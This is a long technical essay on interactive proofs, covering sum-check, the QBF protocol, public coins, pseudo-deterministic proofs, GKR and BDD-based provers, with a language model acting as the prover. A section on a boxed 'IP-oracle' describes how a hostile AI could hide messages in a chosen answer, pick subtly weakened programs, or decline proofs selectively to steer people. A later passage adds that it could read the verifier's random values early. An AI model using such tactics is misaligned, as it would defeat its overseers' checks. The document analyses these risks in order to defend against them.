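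At the end, the verifier computes P(6, 3) directly from the formula. It gets (6 + 3 − 18)(1 − 18) = (−9)(−17) = 153, which matches the last claim, so it accepts.

The linearisation rounds have no counterpart in the sum-check protocol. After round 1, the claim is that the *linearised* polynomial equals 1 at x = 3. In round 2, the prover sends the polynomial as it was before linearisation, 1 − x + x². The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1, gets 1 both times, and checks that the line through these two points equals 1 at x = 3. It doesn't use the polynomial's own value at 3, which is 7. The verifier then discards 3 and draws a fresh value for x.

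The degrees allowed in the five rounds are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. If the formula had been false, an incorrect polynomial in any round could have agreed with the true one at no more points than the degree allowed in that round, so the soundness error is at most 8/101, or about 8 per cent.

In realistic cases the error is tiny. Suppose the formula for the switch game has 100 variables and 500 clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The protocol takes 5,150 rounds. All but the last hundred polynomials have degree at most 2, and the prover sends fewer than 17,000 numbers in total. For n variables, m clauses of this kind and a field of q elements, Katz bounds the error by (3mn + n²)/q. For this formula, using the field of integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound is less than one in ten trillion.

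### The same formula with its quantifiers swapped

"There is a y such that for all x, (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is false, because no single y differs from both values of x. Suppose a prover claims it is true. The operators are now exists y, linearise y, for all x, linearise y and linearise x.

In the first round the true polynomial is the constant 0, which would fail the test. The prover sends y instead, as if y = 1 worked for every x. This polynomial passes, because 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1. If the verifier then draws y = 2, the prover must defend the claim that the linearised polynomial equals 2 there, though it actually equals 0.

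The polynomial before linearisation is y − y². The prover sends 3y − 2y², whose values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so the verifier gets (1 − 2) × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and the test passes. The prover chose this polynomial because it matches the true one at y = 2, where both equal −2. If the verifier kept y = 2, the next claim would be true, the prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept a false formula. The verifier therefore draws a fresh value for y, even though y already has one. The two polynomials agree only at 0 and 2, so 99 of the 101 possible draws leave the prover with another false claim.

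With quantifiers and linearisation, the protocol handles any QBF. The verifier can translate polynomial-memory programs into QBFs by itself, so every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof.

### Why interactive proofs reach no further

The other half of the theorem is that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. Given a claim and the verifier's program, an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the highest probability with which any prover could get the claim accepted. The claim is true if that probability is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3.

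The algorithm searches the tree of all possible conversations. Each branch ends in a finished conversation, and the algorithm counts how many of the verifier's possible coin sequences would produce its side of that conversation and lead it to accept. The algorithm then works backwards to the root, adding the counts for all possible messages where the verifier speaks next and taking the largest count where the prover does, because the prover can choose its best reply. The count at the root, divided by the total number of coin sequences, is the best prover's chance of success. Katz describes the same calculation with probabilities, taking a maximum at the prover's turns and a weighted average at the verifier's.

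The graph non-isomorphism protocol gives a small example. The verifier picks one of two graphs and one of the 720 ways to number six points, so it has 1,440 equally likely choices. If one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of triangles, it can send 60 differently numbered hexagons, each produced by 12 choices, or 10 differently numbered pairs of triangles, each produced by 72. The right reply wins on every choice that produces the message, so the winning choices total 60 × 12 + 10 × 72 = 1,440, and the best prover always succeeds. If both graphs are hexagons, each of the 60 possible messages is produced by 12 choices with graph A and 12 with graph B. Either reply wins on only 12 of those 24, so the winning choices total 60 × 12 = 720, and no prover can succeed more than half the time.

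The tree has exponentially many branches, but the algorithm can search them one at a time and reuse its memory, as in the switch game. It stores the current conversation, a running count for each message in it, and the coin sequence it is testing, all of which have polynomial length.

As it searches, the algorithm finds the reply with the largest count at each of the prover's turns. A program with polynomial memory can therefore act as the best possible prover, whether the claim is true or false. The definition of soundness allows a dishonest prover unlimited computing power, but such a prover would do no better than one with polynomial memory. An honest prover also needs only polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time.

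### Coins that the prover can see

The verifier for QBFs sends only random field elements, so it has *public coins*, meaning that the prover sees every toss. The graph protocol used *private* coins, and showing them to the prover would have let it cheat. The theorem implies that this secrecy is unnecessary, because any problem with a private-coin protocol is in PSPACE, by the tree search, and so has a QBF protocol with public coins. That protocol also accepts every true claim with certainty, even if the original did so only two times in three. But it might need many thousands of messages where the original needed two.

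*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) avoids this growth with the conversion described earlier for graphs. The new verifier asks the prover to show that a large share of the old verifier's coin sequences would have led to acceptance, instead of hiding its coins and testing the prover's reply.

*Lecture 12* (Sudan and Sastry, 2003) sketches how this works for a protocol with one question and one reply. Assume for simplicity that, when the prover gives its best reply, each question the old verifier might ask has either zero or exactly K coin sequences that produce it and lead to acceptance. Many questions must have K such sequences if the claim is true, but only a few can if it is false and the old protocol has been repeated until its error is small. The prover shows that there are many by the same hashing test as for graphs. It must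 find such a question that hashes to the verifier's random target, and give its reply to that question. Another hashing test then shows that about K coin sequences lead from that question to acceptance. The prover produces one of them, and the verifier checks it by running the old program on it.

The new verifier does little extra work. In the conversion given in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (2013), it runs the old verifier exactly once. The honest prover may have to do much more. In the graph protocol, it only has to tell which of two graphs it has received when the coins are private, but with public coins it has to find one that hashes to the target among up to 2 · n! numbered graphs. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion can increase the honest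 prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. According to an earlier version of the paper, a conversion can avoid this if, at every point in the conversation, it is possible to estimate efficiently how many of the verifier's coin sequences fit the messages so far.

### Why the order of messages still matters

The prover sees public coins only after they are tossed, and the protocol would give no protection if it could see them beforehand. Suppose the verifier tosses one coin and accepts if the prover names the side that came up. A prover that answers after the toss always succeeds, while one that answers before the toss succeeds half the time, although the coin is public in both cases. In the tree of conversations, if the prover answers after the toss, we take the maximum over its answers for each side of the coin and then average. If it answers before the toss, we average over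 the coin for each answer and then take the maximum. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026), a paper on quantum computing and interactive proofs, uses trees of this kind for public-coin verifiers and stresses that they keep the messages in order, so that each choice by the prover may depend on earlier coins but the calculation averages over later ones.

Like the sum-check protocol, the QBF protocol relies on this order in every round. In the swapped formula above, the polynomial 3y − 2y² was useless to the prover because the verifier had not yet drawn the next value of y.

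In very short conversations, the prover and verifier can sometimes safely switch order. Suppose the prover sends a message of m bits, and the verifier then tosses coins to test it. If the claim is false, repeating the test with fresh coins can bring the chance that a given message passes below 2^(−m−2). There are only 2ᵐ possible messages, so the chance that at least one of them passes is below 1/4. The verifier can therefore toss all its coins first and show them to the prover, because most of the time no message will pass for a false claim. So any problem with a proof of this kind in which the prover moves first also has a proof in which the verifier moves first.

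This trick requires more coins and longer messages. The increase is manageable when the trick is repeated a fixed number of times, and Babai used it to reduce any fixed number of messages to two. Babai and Moran improved on this by showing how to halve the number of messages even when it grows with the input. But repeating the trick once for every variable in a formula would make the messages exponentially long, so it cannot turn the thousands of rounds of a QBF protocol into a short exchange.

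The order of messages also determines whether later readers can check a proof for themselves. Babai and Moran imagine that humanity agrees on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter. If the verifier tosses coins only once, at the start, this string can replace its message, and later generations can check the prover's recorded reply. A QBF protocol doesn't allow this, because the verifier must toss again after each polynomial arrives. Later readers then have to trust whoever tossed the coins, as with the graph protocol. For such cases, Babai and Moran suggest a coin tosser whom everyone trusts, or a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

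## What the theorem would guarantee about a model's answer

Suppose the hospital manager uses her language model as the prover. The model claims that no rota satisfies her rules, and it must support this claim by sending polynomials to a verifier program on her own computer. If the verifier accepts, she has good reason to believe the claim, even if she suspects the model of carelessness or deceit. This is because soundness holds against every prover, whatever its aims and however it works inside.

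An accepted proof should make her confident only in the formal claim. If the model adds that the trouble is a shortage of night nurses on one ward, the protocol hasn't tested that explanation. The proof also doesn't make the model's next answer more credible. A good record on past questions, by contrast, gives some confidence in every new answer, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how many of the submitted claims are true. Suppose a model submits a million claims, of which only one is true, and proves that one. The rota protocol has an error below one in ten trillion, so the expected number of false claims accepted is less than 0.0000001, and an accepted claim is almost certainly the true one. With an error of 1/3, which the definition allows, the verifier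 could also accept about 333,000 false claims.

The theorem guarantees less about true claims than about false ones. Completeness means that some prover can get a true claim accepted, but a given language model may not be able to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes this difference in the work of Amit and colleagues on Self-Proving Models, which learn to prove each of their answers to a fixed verifier program. The verifier must be sound against every prover, but how often the trained model convinces it has to be measured on a range of inputs.

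If the verifier rejects, the manager knows only that the model failed to prove its claim. In the sum-check and QBF protocols, the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, whatever the coin flips, so she can attribute the rejection to the model rather than to chance. She can't tell whether the claim was false, whether the model made a mistake in a long calculation, or whether it deliberately gave a bad reply.

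### From yes or no to a full answer

The theorem deals only with yes-or-no questions, while people mostly ask models for plans, designs and numbers. Suppose the manager wants the rota with the least overtime, and the model submits one with 412 hours. Her computer can check this rota against the rules and add up the hours, but that doesn't prove that no other rota has less overtime. To prove that, the prover and verifier add "fewer than 412 hours of overtime" to the rules and use the sum-check protocol to show that the number of solutions is zero.

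Several rotas may tie at 412 hours. We can single one out by writing each as a string of 3,600 zeros and ones and asking for the first in dictionary order. The prover can then establish the answer one bit at a time.

The formula (x or y) and (not x or z) from the sum-check example has four solutions. With the variables in the order x, y, z, they are 010, 011, 101 and 111, so the right answer is 010, the first of them. The first and third bits can be 0 because 010 is itself a solution. The second bit has to be 1 because no solution begins with 00, and the prover has to prove that. In general, a 0 in the answer needs no further proof, while a 1 needs a proof that no solution has the same earlier bits followed by a 0. If the prover submits 101, which is also a solution, it has to prove that no solution begins with 0. Two solutions do, so the verifier will almost certainly reject.

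A rota in which forty nurses each work 20 shifts contains 800 ones and would need 800 such proofs, but a single proof can replace them all. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) points out that a prover with polynomial memory can use the sum-check method to show that a solution is the first in dictionary order, by proving that no solution comes earlier. Once the verifier has the submitted string, "comes earlier" is a short formula that mentions each variable at most once. For the string 101, the formula is "not x, or (not y and not z)". In the manager's case, this adds at most 3,600 mentions to a formula that already has 100,000.

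The verifier can't check some answers directly. In the game with 100 switches, a winning first move is a single bit, but the strategy that shows it wins is too long to read. The theorem still applies if a rule picks out one answer and a program with polynomial memory can carry out the rule. Whether any given bit of the answer is a 1 is then a question in PSPACE, and the prover can prove the true reply whether it is yes or no. For an answer of k bits, the verifier runs the protocol k times, and the total error is at most k times that of one run. The first player could play a whole game this way, asking before each of her 50 moves for a setting that keeps the forced win.

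### Why only one answer should count as right

Without a rule that picks out one correct answer, the model can choose among all of them. If a million rotas satisfy the manager's rules, the model's choice can favour certain nurses, or carry a hidden message of about 20 bits to someone who knows the code. The danger is greater with software, because a program can meet its specification and still have a weakness that the specification doesn't cover. A dishonest model could search the correct programs for one with such a weakness. If only one answer counts as right, the model can only supply that answer or fail.

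Goldwasser and colleagues call proofs with this property *pseudo-deterministic*. For each question that has an answer, there must be one fixed answer that some prover can get the verifier to output with probability at least 2/3. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must output either that answer or nothing with probability at least 2/3. If the question has no answer, the verifier must output nothing with at least that probability, whatever the prover does.

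The prover could also hide information in its messages, even if it can't in the answer. The sum-check protocol almost entirely prevents this, because each round has only one correct polynomial. Sending a different one turns a true claim into a false one, unless the two polynomials happen to agree at the next random value.

Singling out one answer can take many messages. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol with a fixed number of messages for finding a renumbering that turns one graph into another. The prover shows that its renumbering comes first in dictionary order by proving that certain pairs of graphs are not isomorphic. But they also prove that no problem as hard as any in NP has a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of messages, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Finding a rota that meets arbitrary rules is one of these problems. For problems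 that can be solved in polynomial time, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which checking that an answer is the right one takes much less time than finding it by the best known methods.

### The IP-oracle

The IP-oracle is a proposal for getting useful work from an AI system that is far more capable than people and may be hostile to them. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions, and a *boxed* system has almost no way to affect the world except through its answers. In the simpler version of the proposal, the NP-oracle, the boxed system looks for a proof of a stated theorem, and a checking program tests the proof, discards it and releases one bit. Nobody reads the proof, so its text can't influence anyone. The IP-oracle replaces the checking program with the verifier of an interactive proof. Either version releases only a bit that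 the question had already determined, or nothing.

One reader objected that such a system would be of little use. It might confirm that a design exists for a molecular machine that meets some specification, but this would bring nobody closer to building it. The proposal's author replied that this describes the NP-oracle. An IP-oracle can handle every problem in PSPACE, and a series of yes-or-no questions can extract the complete design.

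The reply is correct, and the example with 010 shows what interactive proofs add. An NP-oracle can confirm that some design begins with 1, but not that none begins with 0. The boxed system could therefore get a later design released by withholding the earlier ones. An IP-oracle has to prove negative answers too. The reader's point still holds for any single question, though, and reading out a million-bit design could take a million questions.

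A boxed system can still decline to prove something it could prove. The author considers this a potentially fatal obstacle, since a system that picks which questions to answer could steer people towards a plan of its own. The author suggests replacing any system that seems to be holding back, and deciding in advance what to ask after each possible reply. The author also suggests waiting a fixed time before releasing a result, so that the system can't use the delay to send a message.

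How much influence the system gains by refusing to answer depends on how people respond. If they ask a hundred separate questions and note which ones it fails to answer, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns of failure. If they want a single design and throw everything away at the first failure, the only two outcomes are the whole design and nothing. The first design in dictionary order could still be dangerous in a way the specification failed to exclude, but the system would not have picked it because of the danger.

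### Questions to which nobody knows the answer

Because PSPACE is symmetric between yes and no, someone can ask a question without knowing the answer and learn it from whichever side the model proves. An appendix to *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind as a possible later version of Merlin-Bench, the paper's benchmark, in which language models play the prover against fixed verifier programs. Each question would have two separate sessions, one in which the model tries to prove the claim and one in which it tries to prove the opposite. The model would earn credit if the verifier accepted in exactly one session, and that session would give the answer. None of the paper's scores use this version, and the current benchmark asks for proofs only of claims that its makers know to be true.

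For a QBF, the second session runs the same protocol on the negated formula. For the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the model only has to supply, in the second session, a renumbering of the vertices that turns one graph into the other. Suppose completeness and soundness errors are at most 2⁻²³ in each session. A model that can prove the true side fails to earn credit with probability at most 2⁻²², or about once in four million questions. The test gives a wrong answer only if the verifier accepts the false side, which happens at most about once in eight million. A model that can prove neither side will normally fail both sessions, which leaves the question undecided.

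Shu and colleagues give Conway's 99-graph problem as an example. The problem is whether a graph exists with 99 points, each joined to 14 others, in which any two joined points have exactly one common neighbour and any two unjoined points have exactly two. John Conway offered $1,000 for a solution. *On the automorphism group of a putative Conway 99-graph* (2025) describes the problem as open and shows that if such a graph has a symmetry that swaps points in pairs, it has at most six symmetries in all.

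A model could prove that the graph exists by producing it. Epoch AI's *Conway's 99-Graph Problem* asks models to list the graph's 693 lines, which a program then checks. The main risk, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that no such graph exists, in which case every submission will fail, however capable the model. The two-session test would also let a model prove that there is no such graph.

A formula for the problem needs one variable for each of the 4,851 pairs of points, so there are 2⁴⁸⁵¹ possible graphs. Keramatipour (2023) tried programs that search for satisfying assignments in *Approaching the Conway-99 problem using SAT solvers*, and found that they could not settle the problem in a reasonable time. The sum-check protocol would need only 4,851 rounds to check the claim that no such graph exists, but a prover using the obvious method would have to add up 2⁴⁸⁵¹ values.

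### Which questions the theorem covers

Deciding who wins a two-player game is in PSPACE if its positions are short to write down and the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board. An example is deciding whether White can force mate within n² moves in chess on an n-by-n board. With no limit on the number of moves, a game can last exponentially long, and deciding who wins is as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Generalised chess without a limit therefore has interactive proofs only if every such problem is in PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out but few researchers expect. These classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so they don't settle how hard it is to solve ordinary chess, which is a single finite game.

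Planning problems are in PSPACE if each state of the world has a short description and fixed rules determine what each action does. The shortest plan may have exponentially many steps, too many for the verifier to read. The verifier can still ask for a single step, such as the billionth, of the shortest plan that comes first in dictionary order, because a program can follow that plan from the start while storing only the current state and the number of steps so far.

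Checking a finite machine is a similar problem. A lift controller with 200 bits of memory has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, and an engineer may want to know whether it can ever open the doors between floors. Stockmeyer and Meyer's translation turns this kind of question, whether a program can get from one configuration to another, into a QBF. A prover could therefore establish, without listing the states, that the doors never open between floors.

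The theorem also covers whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a given length, say a million symbols, if the verifier has time to read a proof that long. The model can submit such a proof if one exists, and can prove interactively that none exists if the answer is no. Without an interactive proof, it could only report that it had searched and found none. If there is no limit on length, no algorithm can decide the question for every statement, so the problem lies outside PSPACE and has no interactive proof.

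### Conditions of the guarantee

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests repeating the graph protocol until a mistake is less likely than an asteroid strike. The manager then has more reason to worry about whether she has met the conditions for the error bound than about a chance mistake.

The question must be formal because the verifier checks a formula. If a manager writes down the rules for a nurse schedule but forgets to include that one nurse is on leave, even a flawless proof will apply only to the incomplete rules.

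The prover must be unable to predict the verifier's random values. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* notes that the graph protocol relies on a physical assumption, since its coin must stay secret. In the QBF protocol, each value only has to stay unknown until the prover has sent that round's polynomial. A model might read the values early if it has access to the verifier's computer, or it might guess them. If the verifier's random number generator starts from the time of day in seconds, it has only 86,400 possible sequences, and a few values are probably enough to identify the right one. No generator that stretches a short seed is safe against a prover with unlimited computing power, so the verifier needs either physical randomness or an additional assumption that the prover can't break the generator.

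The verifier's program must also be correct and run as written. Testing it with honest provers won't reveal a mistake such as a missing degree check, but a dishonest prover can look for such mistakes.

A lying prover's chance of succeeding at least once grows with each retry. In one of Merlin-Bench's protocols the prover has to identify 24 shuffled graphs, so a lying prover succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. In ten million attempts it would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The benchmark's QBF protocol has an error below 2⁻⁴⁹, so the chance over the same number of attempts would be below one in fifty million.

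Letting the prover take back a single reply is worse than letting it restart the whole session. If the graphs came one at a time and the prover could try a fresh one after each wrong guess, it would need about two tries per graph, or about 48 for all 24. Merlin-Bench avoids both problems by ending the session permanently at the first rejection. Someone who puts the same question to many models, or to one model many times, has to count every attempt, including unreported ones.

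## What the prover has to compute

The hospital manager's verifier can run on a laptop, but the protocol also needs a prover. The theorem sets no limit on the prover's computing power, and in the proofs by Lund and colleagues and by Shamir, the honest prover works through all 2ⁿ settings of a formula's n variables. A practical prover must either find the same replies faster or use a different protocol.

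### The cost of adding everything up

A rota for two nurses over ten days, with three shifts a day, has 60 true-or-false variables. To compute the first polynomial in the sum-check protocol, the prover needs its value at two or more points, and each value is a sum over the 2⁵⁹ settings of the other variables. The prover must therefore add at least 2⁶⁰ terms, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the general count as 2^(m−i) settings in round i for m variables, so the work halves each round and the first few rounds account for nearly all of it.

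*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a prover could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes, even at a generous ten million settings per second. At that speed, 60 variables would take about 3,650 years. A machine 100,000 times faster could handle 60 variables in about two weeks, but would need 40 billion years for 100.

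The prover has to do this much work even for easy formulas. Programs that search for satisfying assignments often rule out billions of settings at once, because the values of a few variables already make the formula false. The textbook prover can't skip those settings, because their polynomials may be nonzero at the verifier's random values.

### Knowing the answer without being able to prove it

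Suppose the manager's rules contain an obvious contradiction: Anna must work on Monday, and Anna must not work on Monday. They also contain a long list of other rules, R, which don't mention Anna's Monday. Write x for "Anna works on Monday". The rules become "x and not x and R", and the first polynomial that an honest prover sends in the sum-check protocol is

N(X − X²),

where N is the number of ways to satisfy R. A model that spots the contradiction knows that this polynomial is 0 at X = 0 and X = 1. But to send the right polynomial, it also has to know N, which has nothing to do with why the rota is impossible. If it sends a wrong N, the verifier's first test still passes, but the next claim is almost certainly false and the model has no honest way to defend it.

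In this case the prover can simply name the two contradictory rules. The verifier can check that they are on the manager's list, and then both parties can run the protocol on those rules alone. This also works when three wards each need a night nurse but only two nurses may work nights. With one variable for each pairing of ward and nurse, the contradiction involves six variables, so the prover only has to sum over 64 settings.

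Reducing the formula to its contradictory part doesn't help when that part is large. If 41 shifts each need a different nurse and there are only 40 nurses, the shifts can't all be covered. The formula for this has 1,640 variables, one for each pairing of a shift with a nurse, and the contradiction depends on all 41 shifts. By the obvious method, the prover would have to add up 2¹⁶⁴⁰ values to prove something that can be explained in a sentence. A model that finds the counting argument would do better to write a formal proof in a system that can express such arguments, where short proofs of this fact exist.

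A model may also be right without having any argument. After seeing thousands of rotas, it might recognise that one with these staffing levels almost never works. Such a judgement could be very accurate, but it gives the model neither a written proof nor the polynomials.

The private-coin protocol for graphs lets a prover make better use of insight. If a model notices that one graph contains a triangle and the other doesn't, it can answer every challenge by looking for a triangle, the same check that convinced it the graphs were different. How much a prover must compute therefore depends on the protocol as well as the problem.

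### How strong an honest prover has to be

A black box that correctly decides every QBF could also prove its own answers, with the help of a simple program. The honest prover's replies can be computed in polynomial memory, so each bit of a reply is the answer to a question in PSPACE, which the program can translate into another QBF in polynomial time. The same holds for any other PSPACE-complete problem.

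Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had introduced this idea in the late 1980s as *program checking*. A checker receives an input and a program that is supposed to solve some problem, and it may run the program on that input and any others. With high probability, the checker must approve the program's answer to the given input if the program is right on every input, and must report a fault if that answer is wrong. Approval applies only to that answer, and the program may still be wrong on other inputs.

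A language model that is good at QBFs could in principle act as the prover without any training on polynomials, but it would need to be extremely reliable. In the game with 100 switches, the honest prover sends up to 17,000 numbers of 61 bits each. Extracting them one bit at a time takes about a million questions, each about a formula much longer than the original. A model that answers 99.999 per cent of such questions correctly, with independent errors, would answer a million without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts.

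Claims that no solution exists are harder to prove. Deciding whether a formula has a solution seems much easier than counting its solutions, but the known protocols for proving that it has none need a prover that can count them. If polynomially many questions about satisfiability were enough to get an exact count, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A different protocol might work with a weaker prover, but whether a prover with the power of NP is enough is an open question. The manager's problem is of this kind, so a program that can tell her whether a rota exists may not be able to prove that none does.

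The computing power the prover needs also has a lower limit. If the honest prover ran in polynomial time, as the verifier does, a single computer could run both and solve the problem without help. Czerner and colleagues point out that for a problem as hard as any in coNP, this would mean randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few researchers expect.

The same limit applies to language models. Most of them are *transformers*, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time, with each piece becoming part of the input for the next. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that may write out polynomially many intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Their theorem assumes an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. Such a model could act as the honest prover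 for every QBF only if P equals PSPACE. The theorem doesn't determine how large a formula any particular model can handle. An agent that can run other programs doesn't have to do the arithmetic in its own text, but one of those programs then has to do it.

### Doubly efficient proofs

For problems solvable in polynomial time, an interactive proof can be practical for both sides. In a *doubly efficient* proof, an honest prover does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the verifier does much less. The idea has also inspired protocols in which the verifier can consult a human judge.

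Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the best-known protocol of this kind in 2008. It checks a calculation written as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates sit in layers, each taking its numbers from the one below. The prover claims an output, and the verifier has to check it without computing the layers in between.

Number the gates in each layer in binary, and let Vᵢ be the polynomial, of degree at most 1 in each variable, whose value at a gate's number is that gate's result. If layer i takes its numbers from layer i + 1, then

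Vᵢ(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c)(Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c)Vᵢ₊₁(b)Vᵢ₊₁(c)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gate numbers b and c in layer i + 1. The polynomial "add" is 1 if gate z adds the results of b and c, and 0 for other combinations of gate numbers. The polynomial "mult" does the same for multiplication. The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 inputs, so the sum-check protocol applies. It turns a claim about one layer into claims about two random points in the layer below, which the verifier then merges into one. As *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) explains, each round of the protocol involves only two layers at a time.

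A small example is the circuit for 3 × 2 + 5 × 4. The input layer holds 3, 2, 5 and 4, the middle layer holds the products 6 and 20, and the output is 26. The wiring is regular enough to allow a shorter sum than the general one.

1. The prover claims that the output is 26 and sends 6 + 14X, a polynomial for the middle layer. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 20, which add up to 26. The verifier draws 3, and the new claim is that the middle layer's polynomial equals 48 there.
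2. The inputs have the polynomial V(b, c) = 3 + 2b − c, which gives 3, 2, 5 and 4 at the four 0/1 points. The middle layer's value at 3 is the sum of (−2 + 5b)V(b, 0)V(b, 1) over b = 0 and b = 1. The prover sends (−2 + 5X)(3 + 2X)(2 + 2X), whose values at 0 and 1 are −12 and 60. They add up to 48, so the verifier draws 2, where the polynomial equals 336.
3. The first factor is 8 at X = 2, so V(2, 0) times V(2, 1) should be 42. The prover sends 7 − Y for V(2, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 6, whose product is 42. The verifier draws 4, and the claim becomes V(2, 4) = 3.
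4. The verifier works out V(2, 4) from the four inputs. It gets 3 + 4 − 4 = 3 and accepts.

The verifier never multiplied 3 by 2 or 5 by 4. In a circuit this small, the protocol takes more work than the calculation, but that changes quickly as circuits grow. For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) gives the verifier's time as about n + d log S, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the prover's as polynomial in S. With a million inputs, a trillion gates and a thousand layers, d log S is about 40,000, so the verifier spends most of its time reading the input. The verifier must also evaluate "add" and "mult" at random points without going through every gate, which requires regular wiring.

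Early programs based on the protocol saved the verifier a lot of time, but the prover remained slow. A parallel version then sped up the prover by a factor of 40 to 100. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses a proof assistant to check the central probability bound, but the step from that bound to the verifier's soundness is still proved only on paper. A neural network's calculation also consists largely of layered additions and multiplications, so related protocols can prove that a certain model produced a certain output, though not that the output is true.

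The number of layers limits what the protocol can do. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before has about as many layers as steps, so checking it takes the verifier as much work as doing the calculation. The midpoint trick used to translate programs into QBFs can reduce the number of layers, but the resulting circuit has gates for every possible configuration of the memory, including those the program never reaches. The prover would need time exponential in the size of the memory, even for a short run.

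In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum removed this obstacle for programs that run in polynomial time and use little memory, at most a small fixed power of the input length. Their verifier takes time close to linear in the input length, the prover takes polynomial time, and the number of messages is fixed. The prover cuts the program's run into shorter runs and sends the configuration at each cut. The protocol checks all the shorter runs together, with much less work than separate checks would take. Checking each one separately would be too much work, and checking only one at random would usually miss a single false run. The protocol repeats this combined check to build up from short runs to long ones.

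Batching relies on protocols in which each round has only one right reply, and the verifier almost certainly rejects a prover who gives any other. The sum-check protocol has this property. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) states the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in a form that also has it, even against provers with unlimited computing power.

None of this makes it easy to find out whether the manager's rota exists, but it suggests a different claim to prove. If a program searches for a rota, rules out every possibility and stops, the prover can try to show that the program ran correctly, instead of adding up 2³⁶⁰⁰ values. The prover's work then depends on how long the search took. A good search program may finish in seconds on a formula whose values the textbook prover could never finish adding up.

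### Decision diagrams that already hold the polynomials

Couillard and colleagues built their QBF solver, blic, on this principle. They looked for an existing method of solving formulas that could also answer the verifier's questions with little extra computation, and found that *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs) could.

A BDD represents a formula as a flow chart. Each node tests one variable and has one arrow for false and another for true, and every path ends at "true" or "false". The variables come in a fixed order, and the program merges any two nodes that lead to the same results. A formula with 2¹⁰⁰ settings may have a BDD with only a few hundred nodes. For some formulas, however, even the smallest BDD is exponentially large.

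The sum-check example (x or y) and (not x or z) has a very small BDD. It tests x first, then only y if x is false, or only z if x is true. To turn a BDD into a polynomial, give each node that tests x the polynomial

(1 − x)(polynomial of the "false" branch) + x(polynomial of the "true" branch).

This is the straight line from Shen's linearisation. For this formula it gives (1 − x)y + xz, which agrees with the formula at all eight 0/1 points. To evaluate this polynomial at x = 5, y = 7 and z = 10, the prover works up from the bottom of the chart and gets −4 × 7 + 5 × 10 = 22. The prover visits each node once, however many settings the formula has.

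A single evaluation gives the number of solutions. When a polynomial has degree at most 1 in every variable, setting every variable to 1/2 gives the average of its values at the 0/1 points. In the example, this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so half of the eight settings are solutions. The verifier therefore first asks for the value at this point. In the field, 1/2 is the number that gives 1 when doubled, which is 51 modulo 101.

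The verifier also asks about polynomials that have not yet been linearised, and Couillard and colleagues found that these also appear while the solver runs. To join two BDDs with "and", the standard algorithm splits both on the first variable, joins the two "false" branches and the two "true" branches, and continues downwards. In the example, it starts with the product of x + y − xy and 1 − x + xz. When x is 0, the factors are y and 1. When x is 1, they are 1 and z. Splitting on x gives (1 − x)(y × 1) + x(1 × z), which is the product linearised in x. If the algorithm goes through the diagrams one variable at a time, its half-finished diagrams represent the polynomials the prover needs. The solver only has to record them and evaluate them at the verifier's points.

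Couillard and colleagues tested blic on 172 false formulas from a 2022 competition for QBF solvers, with a limit of ten minutes each. Blic solved 96. Among three leading solvers, CAQE solved 98, PGBDDQ 91 and DepQBF 87, but CAQE produced no certificates. DepQBF was about ten times faster than blic on some formulas. Running blic's prover took on average about 2.8 times as long as finding the answer. The comparison favoured methods based on BDDs, because the team left out the competition's other main track, whose formulas have too many variables for BDDs to work well without further improvements.

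The gain in checking was much larger. One family of formulas describes a game in which two players take turns placing dominoes on a row of squares. PGBDDQ, which also uses BDDs, writes a certificate for its answer, and a separate program checks the certificate. The table gives the results for the true version of each formula at three board sizes.

| Squares | Checking time, blic | Checking time, PGBDDQ | Data sent, blic | Certificate, PGBDDQ |
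|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 s | 80 s | 12 MiB | 199 MiB |
| 25 | 0.14 s | 239 s | 24 MiB | 567 MiB |
| 40 | 0.95 s | 5,141 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |

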